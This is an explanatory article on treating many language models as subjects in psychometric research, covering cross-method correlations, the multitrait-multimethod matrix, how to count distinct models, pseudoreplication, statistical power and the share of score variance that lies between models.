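# Using many different language models as subjects for measuring psychological traits

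## Language models as subjects in trait measurement

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures traits. A trait is a stable tendency on which people differ, such as caution or agreeableness, and psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires, ratings by acquaintances or tests of behavior. Researchers have recently begun to give such tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, reviewed this work, which measures the models themselves rather than using them to measure humans. A model's "trait" here means a systematic pattern in what it writes. Ye and colleagues do not assume that a model has any inner experience.

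Many of these tests are self-reports, in which the model answers questions about itself, usually on a rating scale. A model that agrees with "I avoid unnecessary risks" gets a higher score for caution, but the score may not reflect how the model acts. To find out, a researcher has to measure caution a second way, for instance by counting how many risky requests the model declines, and see whether the two measures agree.

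### Why one model is not enough

This kind of agreement between questionnaire and behavior scores is a correlation, so measuring it requires subjects that differ. Human studies use different people, but one language model in its default state, with no instruction to play a character, supplies only one pair of scores, which is a single data point. The solution is to use many existing models as subjects, with one pair of scores for each. Here are invented scores for five models.

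| Model | Questionnaire score for caution (1 to 5) | Risky requests declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 20 |
| B | 2.5 | 35 |
| C | 3.0 | 25 |
| D | 3.5 | 45 |
| E | 4.0 | 50 |

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where x is the questionnaire score, y the behavior score, and a bar marks the mean across models. The means are 3.0 and 35. The products of the deviations add up to 35, the squared deviations to 2.5 and 650, and r comes out at 35/√1625, or about .87. This is a cross-method correlation: a correlation, across subjects, between scores for one trait from two different methods.

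If we keep only row C, the mean is C's score, so every deviation is zero and the formula yields 0/0. The formula also yields 0/0 if all five models score exactly 3.0 on the questionnaire, however much their behavior varies.

Testing model C a thousand times does not help much. Its answers will vary somewhat from run to run, but this is within-model variance, and no run of the questionnaire is paired with a particular run of the behavior test. Repetition makes C's scores more precise but still yields only one data point. The researcher needs variance between models, and it is not obvious that models differ enough to provide it. In *LLMs Aren’t Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list differences between individuals as one of six defining features of a personality trait, and they doubt that current models meet this condition.

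### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Even a correlation of .87 would not show what the two measures have in common. Perhaps the models that decline risky requests also score high on questionnaires for politeness, tidiness and everything else. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the standard tool for this problem. It calls every test a "trait-method unit" because a score depends partly on the trait and partly on how it is measured. Two questionnaires may therefore agree simply because both are questionnaires. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher has to measure each of at least two traits by each of at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix contains all the correlations among the resulting measures.

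One of the matrices Campbell and Fiske reprinted is small enough to show in full. It concerns knowledge rather than personality, but the logic is the same. The subjects answered questions about both mechanical and electrical facts, each in verbal and pictorial form. The values in parentheses are reliabilities, which express how consistently a measure agrees with itself.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
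|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | .63 | (.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | .61 | .45 | (.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | .49 | .51 | .64 | (.67) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, and here they correlate at .61 and .51. Second, these correlations should exceed those between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are .49 and .45. They do, though only narrowly for electrical facts. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but they don't, because those are .63 and .64. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which can be tested only with at least three traits. Psychologists call the first requirement convergent validity and the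 other three discriminant validity.

Knowledge of mechanical facts tested in words correlates almost as strongly with knowledge of electrical facts tested in pictures, so the correlations of .61 and .51 are not enough to show that the test succeeded. Campbell and Fiske cite an estimate that a single general factor accounts for 61 percent of the systematic variance, while the difference between mechanical and electrical content accounts for little more than 11 percent. They add that nobody can interpret this general factor from the matrix alone. It could be real shared competence picked up in workshops, or it could equally come from the multiple-choice format or from differences in the subjects' motivation and practice at taking tests. A population of language models raises the same difficulty, with general capability in place of test-taking skill.

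In a starker example of theirs, peers' ratings of intelligence among 166 people correlated .46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but also .46 with an objective measure of effort. Campbell and Fiske found such results typical. In most of the human data they could collect, the method accounted for more variance than the trait did. A personality test for language models that fails these requirements therefore has a problem that was also common in tests of people.

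Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the scheme uses raw correlations, which mix real relations with measurement error, and includes no significance tests. Their replacement uses several indicators per measure to estimate correlations free of measurement error, then formally tests each requirement. They demonstrated it on 18,047 students. A few dozen language models would hardly be enough to fit such a statistical model, so for now researchers mostly have to rely on the 1959 comparisons.

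Marsh and colleagues also discuss Campbell and Fiske's earlier concession that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. For example, a habit of agreeing with any statement interferes with measuring caution, but a tester studying compliance would want to measure that habit.

### How a model is made and how it takes a questionnaire

Ye and colleagues divide the training of a language model into two phases. In pre-training, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet-scale text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, so after a questionnaire item it may produce an answer or more items. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, typically using a smaller set of human-annotated examples or human feedback on the model's outputs. Most models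 the public uses have been through both phases.

A model family is a group of models that share a developer, base weights or a training recipe. Meta's Llama 2 family, for example, has six models, with a base model and a post-trained "Chat" version at each of three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can create a similar relationship between models from different companies.

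To give a model a questionnaire, a researcher puts an item such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" into a prompt with the rating scale and asks for a number. Some items are reverse-keyed, so that agreement indicates a low level of the trait, and the researcher flips those scores before averaging. Each item often goes into a fresh conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Because a model normally picks its tokens with some randomness, the same item can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. The researcher can repeat every item many times and take the mean, or use the probability the model assigns to each point on the scale, if the developer makes those probabilities available. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports running each item 30 times, and for the seven models with visible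 probabilities, the scores from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (r = .999).

Well-known inventories are widely available online, so a model's pre-training data may include the items and discussions of how to score them, a problem with no close parallel in human testing. Ye and colleagues call this data contamination and warn that a model's answers may then reflect memorized patterns instead of its own tendencies.

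### Natural and created variance

*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1957) divides psychology by the source of the variation it studies. Experimenters study variation they create themselves, and correlational psychologists study variation that already exists between individuals, groups and species. Experiments allow tight control and confident statements about causes. Correlational work can study what nobody can control because, as Cronbach put it, nature has been experimenting since the beginning of time. With language models, the existing variation comes from developers instead of nature.

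Contreras used the natural variance among 25 existing models from 17 developers. The study gave each model one self-report score per trait and compared those scores with human ratings of what the same models wrote in response to ordinary requests. The average correlation over five traits was .09. This result concerns differences between systems that people actually use, so it matters to anyone who hopes to rank products by their questionnaire answers. The design's weakness is that the models' traits were not randomly assigned. A more cautious model probably also differs from the others in size, age, developer and training data, and any of these could produce a correlation or hide one.

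Created variance is variation that researchers produce by treating versions of the same model differently. The easiest method is a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a particular character. Researchers can also use steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it generates text, or fine-tuning, which continues its training on selected examples. Because the researcher decides which version gets which treatment, and the underlying model stays the same, size and ancestry cannot explain the resulting differences.

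But if a researcher tells each of the five models in the invented table to be timid, and then to be reckless, any competent assistant will endorse more cautious statements and decline more requests under the timid persona than under the reckless one. The two measures will then move together almost perfectly within every model, even if the default scores in the table were unrelated, because one instruction drives both. The correlation shows how well a model follows instructions, and perhaps nothing else.

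### Eighteen models, each with 1,250 profiles

The best-known study built on created variance is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). Later versions of the preprint added newer systems, and a journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It covers 18 models, so readers could easily mistake it for a study with 18 subjects.

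Serapio-García and colleagues measured the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) with two inventories, one of 300 items and one of 44. Every prompt told the model to respond in line with a short biography, such as that of someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. The researchers combined 50 biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five formats for the answer scale in 1,250 ways, and gave each model both inventories under every combination. These prompted profiles were the statistical subjects. The researchers correlated the two inventories across the profiles for each model separately, so the study has 18 such correlations, whereas a study of natural variance would have one.

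Agreement between the two inventories differed sharply with the models' training. In the three Llama 2 base models, scores on the two were unrelated, with average correlations between −.01 and .00. The average correlation was .59 in the smallest Chat version and .82 in the other two, and it reached .90 in GPT-4o and in the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM. Following Campbell and Fiske's logic, the researchers also required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait ones by at least .40 on average, and several of the larger post-trained models met this criterion.

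Two questionnaires are fairly similar methods, so Serapio-García and colleagues also ran a harder test. They wrote stronger personas from 104 trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "extremely", covering nine levels of each trait. Four models wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 personas they had used to answer the questionnaire, and separate software rated the personality visible in the posts. Trait scores from the questionnaire and the posts correlated .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on humans.

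That comparison favors the models, because the human subjects came as they were, whereas the personas ran from one extreme of each trait to the other, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. More important, the same adjectives preceded both tasks in the prompts. A model that is given the words "extremely talkative", and then both describes itself as talkative and writes like a talkative person, has applied one description to two tasks. Serapio-García and colleagues come close to this reading when they suggest that the mechanisms behind instruction following also help models emulate personality. That reading would also explain why the base models did poorly. The study still serves its other purpose of showing that developers can shape how a model presents itself.

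Later work shows that persona prompts do not always affect behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 character descriptions with changes to sampling settings and system prompts alone, in 11 models and on four behavioral tasks, with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The characters made self-reports more consistent across conversations in three quarters of the model-task pairs. But none of the nine models whose self-reports had failed to predict behavior improved enough to count as a success, and on the honesty task the correlation fell from .53 to .38. The result may differ from the earlier one partly because these prompts described characters instead of specifying trait levels one adjective at a time. Variance created by prompts seems more informative when it fails to carry over to behavior than when it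 succeeds. If a prompt changes the self-report but not the behavior, the self-report is a poor guide to at least that change.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for personas of 75 public figures and fictional characters. Across the personas, self-reports correlated .80 on average with choices in described situations and .71 with ratings of free-form answers. In comparisons modeled on Campbell and Fiske, scores for the same trait from different methods agreed more than scores for different traits in 68 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that their checks cannot determine how much of the agreement comes from the persona and how much from the style of the model playing it.

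The .80 figure and the .09 from Contreras can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The two studies used different traits and different tests of behavior, which explains some of the gap, but they also had different subjects. A model may play a cautious character consistently even if its default self-description is almost no guide to its default behavior.

Claims about existing, unmodified models depend on natural variance, which can mislead in several ways. If a model's answers vary considerably between prompts and runs, a gap between two models may be mostly noise. Response bias, a tendency to favor one end of the scale or one labeled option regardless of the item, can produce different scores for models that do not differ in the trait. More capable models may do better on both tests for reasons unrelated to caution, which would make the measures correlate. Models related by family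 or distillation may score alike because of their shared origin, so 25 models may provide only as much information as far fewer independent subjects. Post-training may also push assistants toward one agreeable profile, and the narrower range of scores weakens correlations even when the underlying relation is intact. In the invented table, for example, removing models A and E lowers the correlation from .87 to .50.

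## What counts as one model, and how many a study needs

Researchers who use language models as subjects first have to decide what counts as one model, a question that rarely arises in studies of people. Developers release models in sets, and other people then modify and republish them. The same collection of files can supply twenty subjects under one rule and several hundred under another, and the number of subjects limits the precision of any correlation across models.

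### Sizes, modes, versions, fine-tunes and merges

Developers often release one model in several sizes. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models and counted the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents because they are distinct trained systems. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, counted the same way, so four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 make up eight of their 17 models. Counting each size separately assumes that separate training runs can produce different traits, even if the developer used much the same data and training methods.

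Some evidence supports the assumption. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) scored 50 models on the dimension that best separated their questionnaire answers. The scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. These gaps cover 64 and 71 percent of the range. But Plisiecki and colleagues chose the two pairs to illustrate how far sibling models can differ, and siblings that differ on one dimension may still be alike in many other ways.

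Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Switching it on doesn't change the model's parameters, so counting the two modes separately assumes that a change of setting makes a new individual. Meyer and colleagues gave their personality inventory to ten proprietary models in both modes and still counted ten respondents. That seems right, since a person who answers once quickly and once after careful thought is still one person. The case is different when a developer trains a reasoning model separately, as with DeepSeek R1, which Contreras counted alongside DeepSeek V3.2.

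Updates make it hard to say what counts as one model. Plisiecki and colleagues counted the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 as three subjects, which assumes that each update changed the model enough to make it a separate subject. One name can also cover several systems. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that providers update models silently, and cites research that found substantial shifts in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. If a researcher gives the questionnaire in April and the behavior test in June, the two scores may come from different systems. Recording exact version identifiers and running both tests close together reduces this risk.

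Other people also fine-tune released models or merge them, which means combining the weights of two or more, sometimes without further training. Researchers who count a fine-tune as a new subject are assuming that the added training changed the trait they are measuring. Training on legal documents may not affect a model's caution, whereas training on examples of refusals could change it a lot. Merges are harder to justify as new subjects, because a merge that scores somewhere between the models it combines adds hardly any information.

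What counts as one model depends on the study's question. If the question is whether questionnaire scores help a buyer choose between products, a study can reasonably count every product. Testing whether two methods measure the same trait requires subjects whose traits could have come out differently, and a near copy of another model hardly qualifies. Meyer and colleagues describe what constitutes a "model individual" as an open question.

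### How 3,862 leaderboard entries became 591 subjects

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, describe in unusual detail how they dealt with near copies. They were studying ability, not personality, and wanted to know whether models that do well on one test do well on others. On March 8, 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and benchmark results. They proposed a scale of uniqueness:

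| Uniqueness | Kinds of model |
|---|---|
| Most | New architectures trained from scratch |
| Moderate | Large pre-trained models, merges with significant further training, specialized models with unusual fine-tuning |
| Less | Ordinary fine-tunes, merges with minimal adjustment |
| Least | Models with adjusted parameters, replicas and clones |

They concede that the boundaries are fluid, and the pruning itself relied on cruder signals.

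The first cut used DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm that groups models within a set distance of each other and leaves isolated models ungrouped. Ilić and Gignac set the distance at 0.33 and the minimum cluster size at two, after checking how different settings affected groups of known near copies. This reduced the list to 2,680 models. A weakness of the method is that if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three end up in one cluster even when A and C are far apart. Ilić and Gignac also don't specify which measurements define the distance. If these were benchmark scores, this step removed models because they scored alike, which could alter the correlations the study examined.

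Three months later, 264 of the 2,680 models were no longer on the site. Ilić and Gignac dropped those, along with one of two entries whose names differed only in capitalization, which left 2,415. They then drew two smaller samples separately from these. For the first, they judged whether models were distinct from their names and parameter counts, looking for signs such as version numbers and merge labels, and removed 816 models to leave 1,599. For the second, they computed the Levenshtein distance between names, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other. They treated two models as too similar if their names were within 20 edits of each other and their parameter counts matched. This left 591 models, 15 percent of the original list, and the article's main results come from these.

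Name similarity is a poor test of distinctness. Twenty edits can completely rewrite any name of up to 20 characters, so the rule would treat models from two unrelated developers called alpha/heron-7b and zeta/quartz-7b (invented names) as duplicates if their parameter counts matched. Yet it would keep two light fine-tunes of one base model if their names were long and different. It always keeps two sizes of one release, because their parameter counts differ. The median size in the final sample was 7.24 billion parameters, about that of Mistral 7B, a popular starting point for fine-tunes at the time, so many of the 591 models may well be derived from it.

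Ilić and Gignac reply that models also differ in training duration, tokenization and optimization algorithm, among other things. This is a good defense for models trained from scratch, but a fine-tune normally inherits its tokenizer and nearly all its training from its parent. Their better argument is that the samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models gave very similar results, so the findings do not depend on the exact cutoff. But all three samples probably still contain related models, so the similar results don't make the 591 independent. Records of each model's base model would have been a better guide to which models are related than their names.

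### Why repeated runs do not add subjects

Suppose 25 models each answer a questionnaire 30 times. The data file has 750 rows, and statistical software will treat every row as a subject unless the researcher prevents it. If the correlation between questionnaire and behavior across the 25 models is .20, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.21 to .55, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Now suppose the researcher enters all 750 rows, pairing each run with its model's behavior score. If each model's runs agree closely, the correlation stays near .20, but the interval shrinks to .13 to .27. This makes the result look firm, even though the data still cover only 25 models.

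Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. To avoid it, Lin distinguishes the unit of observation, the experimental unit and the unit of analysis. The unit of observation is a single response to a single item. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, which in a comparison across models is the model. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that fresh runs of one model may well be independent draws from its distribution of outputs, but they share the same parameters and training history, so they are not independent in the way different people are.

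Survey statisticians express the cost of such clustering as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

$$\text{DEFF}=1+\rho(\bar{n}-1)$$

Here n̄ is the average number of observations per model and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same model. With 30 runs per model and a ρ of .9, the design effect is 27.1, so the 750 rows give about as much information for estimating an average score as 28 independent rows would.

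The simplest remedy is to average each model's runs into one score. Contreras weighted each of a model's 15 runs by 1/15 in the factor analysis, so that every model counted once. Multilevel models, which estimate variation between and within models separately, keep every response, but Lin recommends them only with about 20 models or more. With fewer than about five, Lin would treat any result as a description of those models alone. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for one common correction, cluster-robust standard errors, at about 50 clusters (here, models). It reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5 percent false-positive rate actually has one of 8 to 12 percent. Lin doubts that any single cutoff works, because the error also depends on how strongly answers cluster by model and on whether every model contributes the same number of answers.

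Studies often test a small number of models many times. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tested nine models, giving each one seven questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. These 90 rounds of testing may describe the nine models well, but a correlation across models would still be based on nine subjects.

Repeating a questionnaire on the same model is still useful, because noise in each model's score weakens correlations. Lin suggests repeating it until the 95% interval around the model's mean narrows to, say, ±0.2 on a five-point scale. After that, the money is probably better spent on another model. A researcher who cares only about a few particular models can also treat the questions as the independent units, but the conclusions then generalize to other questions, not to other models.

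### How precise a correlation is

The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is Fisher's method. It converts r to a quantity whose sampling error is nearly normal and hardly depends on the true correlation:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

For r = .40, z is .424. With 25 models the standard error is .213, so the 95% interval for z is .424 ± 1.96 × .213, or .006 to .842. Converting back gives correlations from .01 to .69, so the true relation could be negligible or very strong. The following table shows how the interval changes with the number of models, and the probability of a statistically significant result at each sample size if the true correlation is .40.

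| Independent models | 95% interval around r = .40 | Chance of detecting a true correlation of .40 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −.36 to .84 | about 18% |
| 25 | .01 to .69 | about 51% |
| 50 | .14 to .61 | about 83% |
| 244 | .29 to .50 | over 99% |

To detect a correlation of .40 with 80% probability, the usual target for statistical power, a study needs

$$N\approx\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.424}\right)^2+3\approx 47$$

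models. Contreras, whose strongest correlation between self-report and human ratings was .40, gives a similar figure of about 50. Weaker correlations need far more: about 85 models for .30 and 194 for .20. Even the impressive .87 from the invented table of five models in the previous section has an interval from just below zero to .99.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 25 models, only correlations of about .40 or more pass the usual test. If the true correlation is .20, every significant positive result from a study of this size will be at least about twice the true value.

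All these figures assume that the models are independent and their scores are roughly normally distributed. Contreras used bootstrapping, which recomputes the correlation many times on models redrawn from the sample, and got an interval of −.18 to .70 for the same r of .40, noticeably wider than Fisher's. Relatedness between models also lowers the effective sample size, the number of independent subjects that would give the same precision.

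### Few models and many items

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that account for the correlations among many items. Human studies usually have far more respondents than items, but studies of language models often have far fewer. Contreras analyzed 240 items with 25 models. Those items form 28,680 pairs, and even if the items were all unrelated, about 1,400 of the pairs would correlate beyond ±.40 by chance. Researchers using factor analysis can easily mistake clumps of these chance correlations for traits.

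The number of models also limits how many dimensions a study can find. Data from N models can vary along at most N − 1 dimensions, however many items the questionnaire has. With two models, one dimension explains all the differences between them. When Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models a questionnaire on coping, only two answered every item, so the first component necessarily accounted for 100 percent of the variance, as they point out. The problem is less obvious in their results for the HEXACO inventory, which has 100 items and aims to measure six traits. Thirty-one models completed it, and parallel analysis, which retains the dimensions that are stronger than those in random data, kept 30, the most that 31 models allow.

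When Contreras used the same procedure, it suggested 19 factors, many of them apparently artifacts of method. Contreras settled on five, partly because they reappeared in a second set of runs. But both sets came from the same 25 models, so this shows that the factors are stable across runs, not that they would appear in another group of models. Repeating the analysis without each developer's models in turn is a more informative check. Most factors still appeared, but without OpenAI's four models the verbosity factor changed substantially. Its similarity to the original fell to .61, where 1 is a perfect match and .95 is the usual standard for calling two factors equivalent.

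### How recent studies chose their models

Researchers have chosen their samples in quite different ways. Meyer and colleagues tried to include nearly every eligible model on Hugging Face. They looked for models with public weights, instruction tuning and between 1 and 70 billion parameters, found 46, and added ten proprietary ones. This leaves little room for picking convenient models, but it gives more weight to developers who release many sizes. The stated criteria do not exclude the many fine-tunes that hobbyists publish, so a further rule about derivatives presumably excluded many models. Two years earlier, Ilić and Gignac had 2,415 entries from the same site even after their first cuts.

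Plisiecki and colleagues reached all 50 of their models through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway that offers many companies' models through one interface, so every model got its prompts by the same route. The panel resembles what a paying customer can choose from, but it is still a convenience sample. It mixes recent models with ones as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 19 of the 50 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

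Contreras deliberately chose 25 models from 17 developers to vary country, size, architecture and openness. Thirteen of the developers have only one model in the sample, which probably brings it closer to independence than the other samples. But the sample is small and depends on one researcher's judgment of what counts as variety. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent panel, with 244 models from 49 families.

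| Study | Models | Route to the sample | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 | Large panel | 49 families, about 5 models each |
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 | Near-complete enumeration, plus proprietary models | 46 open, 10 proprietary |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 | One commercial gateway | 16 providers, about 3 models each |
| Contreras | 25 | Deliberate spread | 17 developers, about 1.5 models each |

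### Models that exist and models that could exist

Near-complete enumeration raises an odd problem. A confidence interval normally expresses how far a sample may differ from the population behind it. If a study includes every model that meets its criteria, the sample is the population, and the correlation among those models involves no sampling error at all. Survey statisticians handle the cases in between by multiplying the standard error by

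$$\sqrt{\frac{M-N}{M-1}}$$

where M is the size of the population. If 50 suitable models existed and a study tested 46, the standard error would shrink to 29 percent of its usual size, and with all 50 it would be zero. Errors of measurement would remain, since another set of questions might give different scores.

Yet Meyer and colleagues report ordinary Fisher confidence intervals for their 56 models. For example, the correlation between answers to normally keyed and reverse-keyed agreeableness items was .61, with an interval from .42 to .75. They also describe the sample as still small for studying individual differences. The intervals and the remark about sample size make sense only if their claims extend beyond these 56 models to a hypothetical population of models that developers could have built, or may yet build, by similar methods.

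Most readers want a claim that extends to future models, because a description of existing models goes out of date quickly. About a tenth of the models in Ilić and Gignac's list disappeared in three months. But existing models are not a random sample of possible ones. Developers copy each other's successful methods, and next year's methods may differ from all of this year's. An ordinary confidence interval covers only chance variation in which models the current methods produce, and only if those models are produced independently. It is better read as a minimum for the uncertainty about future models. The interval matters much less to a buyer choosing among the models now on sale, who can use the correlation in a complete panel of them directly.

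## How much of the variation in scores lies between models

Testing more models makes a cross-method correlation more precise, but the models also have to differ in their scores. Much of the variation in questionnaire answers may come from the questions rather than the models, since almost any assistant will agree more strongly with "I try to be polite" than with "I lose my temper easily".

### Splitting an answer into parts

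Here are hypothetical answers from three models to three items of a caution questionnaire with a five-point scale. Each entry is a model's average answer over many runs.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Model Q | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Model R | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Item mean | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Model R averages half a point above the grand mean of 3.5, and so does item 3. If only these two effects mattered, R would answer item 3 with 3.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 4.5. R's average answer to item 3 is 4.0, so the combination of this model and this item lowers the answer by half a point. A single run may also give a 3 or a 5.

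The crossed random-effects model, a standard tool in psychometrics, writes all this as one equation:

$$y_{mir}=\mu+a_m+b_i+c_{mi}+e_{mir}$$

y is the answer of model m to item i on run r, and μ is the grand mean. The model effect a is a model's average minus the grand mean. The item effect b reflects how readily models in general agree with an item. The model-by-item effect c is what remains of a model's typical answer to an item after subtracting μ, a and b, such as the −0.5 for R on item 3. The noise term e is the difference between the answer on one run and the model's typical answer to that item. "Crossed" means that every model answers every item. "Random effects" means that the analysis treats the models and items as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each effect varies. The variances of a, b, c and e add up to the total variance, and the between-model share is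 the variance of a divided by that total.

To separate the model-by-item effect from noise, a study needs at least two runs of every item on every model. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes a design that crossed persons, models, prompt templates, formats and views to separate 31 effects. It had only one observation per combination, so its highest-order interaction remained mixed with noise. Making a model always pick its most likely token doesn't solve the problem, because the repeats become identical, the analysis shows no noise, and any accident of that one answer counts as a model-by-item effect. A careful study also varies the wording of the instructions, so that researchers can separate a model's reaction to the wording from its reaction to the items.

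The variance between models is hard to estimate from only a few models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) used simulated data from three models and estimated the variance between them at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. If other errors are negligible and the models are independent, the interval for ten models runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it, and the interval for 244 models runs from 16 percent below the estimate to 20 percent above it.

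### Three percent of what?

Zierahn and colleagues first compared five Big Five inventories on content validity, which is how well a test's items suit the trait and the subjects. Items written for humans did not reach an adequate level, but items adapted for language models could. The researchers then gave the inventory that did best to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total score variance. Questions that make no sense for a chatbot, such as those about parties or childhood, are unlikely to explain this result, because the inventory was chosen for its content validity.

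If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their variance is 1.44. If 3% of that variance lies between models, the variance between models is 0.043, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Most models would then fall within 0.2 points of the average.

What the 3 percent implies depends on what makes up the other 97 percent. If the total is the variation in answers to single items, it includes differences between items and run-to-run noise, both of which shrink or cancel when a researcher averages many items. If it is the variation in finished trait scores, the researcher has already averaged the items. Much of the other 97 percent could then be differences between traits, since assistants may nearly all score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. The calculations below assume the first reading, which is more favorable for ranking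 models.

Other measures yield quite different shares. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six models, model identity accounted for 4.4 percent of the variance in ratings of relatedness, but 36 percent for reading hallucinations and 49 percent for recognition accuracy. The two higher figures are on a different scale, since in both cases the total variance exceeds the variance between language models by exactly 3.29, the fixed noise variance in a logistic model of yes-or-no outcomes. The contrast with the ratings is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

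Differences between models can account for much of the variation in scores when models act as judges. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports how several providers' models scored the same calls on qualities such as sentiment and integrity. On average, 34.4 percent of the variance came from the calls, 33.4 percent from overall differences between providers, and 32.2 percent from everything else. The calls accounted for 74 percent of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13 percent in integrity scores.

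Percentages from different studies often have different denominators. When Plisiecki and colleagues compared 45 questionnaire scores across their models, one component explained 47.1 percent of the variance. They had already reduced each questionnaire to one standardized score per model, so nearly all the variance in their analysis lay between models. Their 47.1 percent therefore reflects how closely differences between models on one questionnaire track differences on the others, rather than how large those differences are, which is what the 3 percent measures.

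A test can produce a stable average result and still be poor at ranking subjects. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* discusses this "reliability paradox" in human experiments. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of words that spell other colors. Nearly everybody slows down by a similar amount, which makes the effect easy to replicate, but the small differences between people limit how reliably the task can rank them. A questionnaire on which every assistant scores as friendly and calm would have the same weakness.

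### Why a small share can still give a reliable ranking

Reliability is the correlation to expect between the models' scores and their scores on another set of similar items. For an average over n items with R runs each, it is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\dfrac{\sigma_c^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{nR}}$$

The item effect is not in the formula because every model answers the same items, so an item that is easy to agree with raises all scores equally. The item effect would matter if the models answered different items, or if a regulator compared each score with a fixed cutoff. The model-by-item effect and the noise stay in the formula, but their contributions shrink as the number of items grows.

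Suppose 3 percent of the variance lies between models and the other 97 percent is independent item-level noise. With 60 items, the reliability is .03/(.03 + .97/60), or .65.

| Items in the average | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | .03 |
| 12 | .27 |
| 60 | .65 |
| 300 | .90 |

If 40 of the 97 percentage points come from differences between items, which cancel when every model answers the same items, the reliability rises to .76 with 60 items and .94 with 300. A small share of variation between models therefore doesn't necessarily make a ranking unreliable, but the items have to measure the same trait. A 60-item Big Five inventory has only about 12 items per trait, which gives a reliability of .27 if none of the 97 points cancel. A 300-item inventory has about 60 per trait.

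Low reliability lowers the correlation a study observes between two methods. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If caution as measured by a 12-item questionnaire has a true correlation of .60 with a perfectly reliable behavior test, a study will find only .31 on average. If the questionnaire's reliability were .90, the study would find .57. A weak correlation between questionnaire and behavior may therefore be partly due to the questionnaire's short length.

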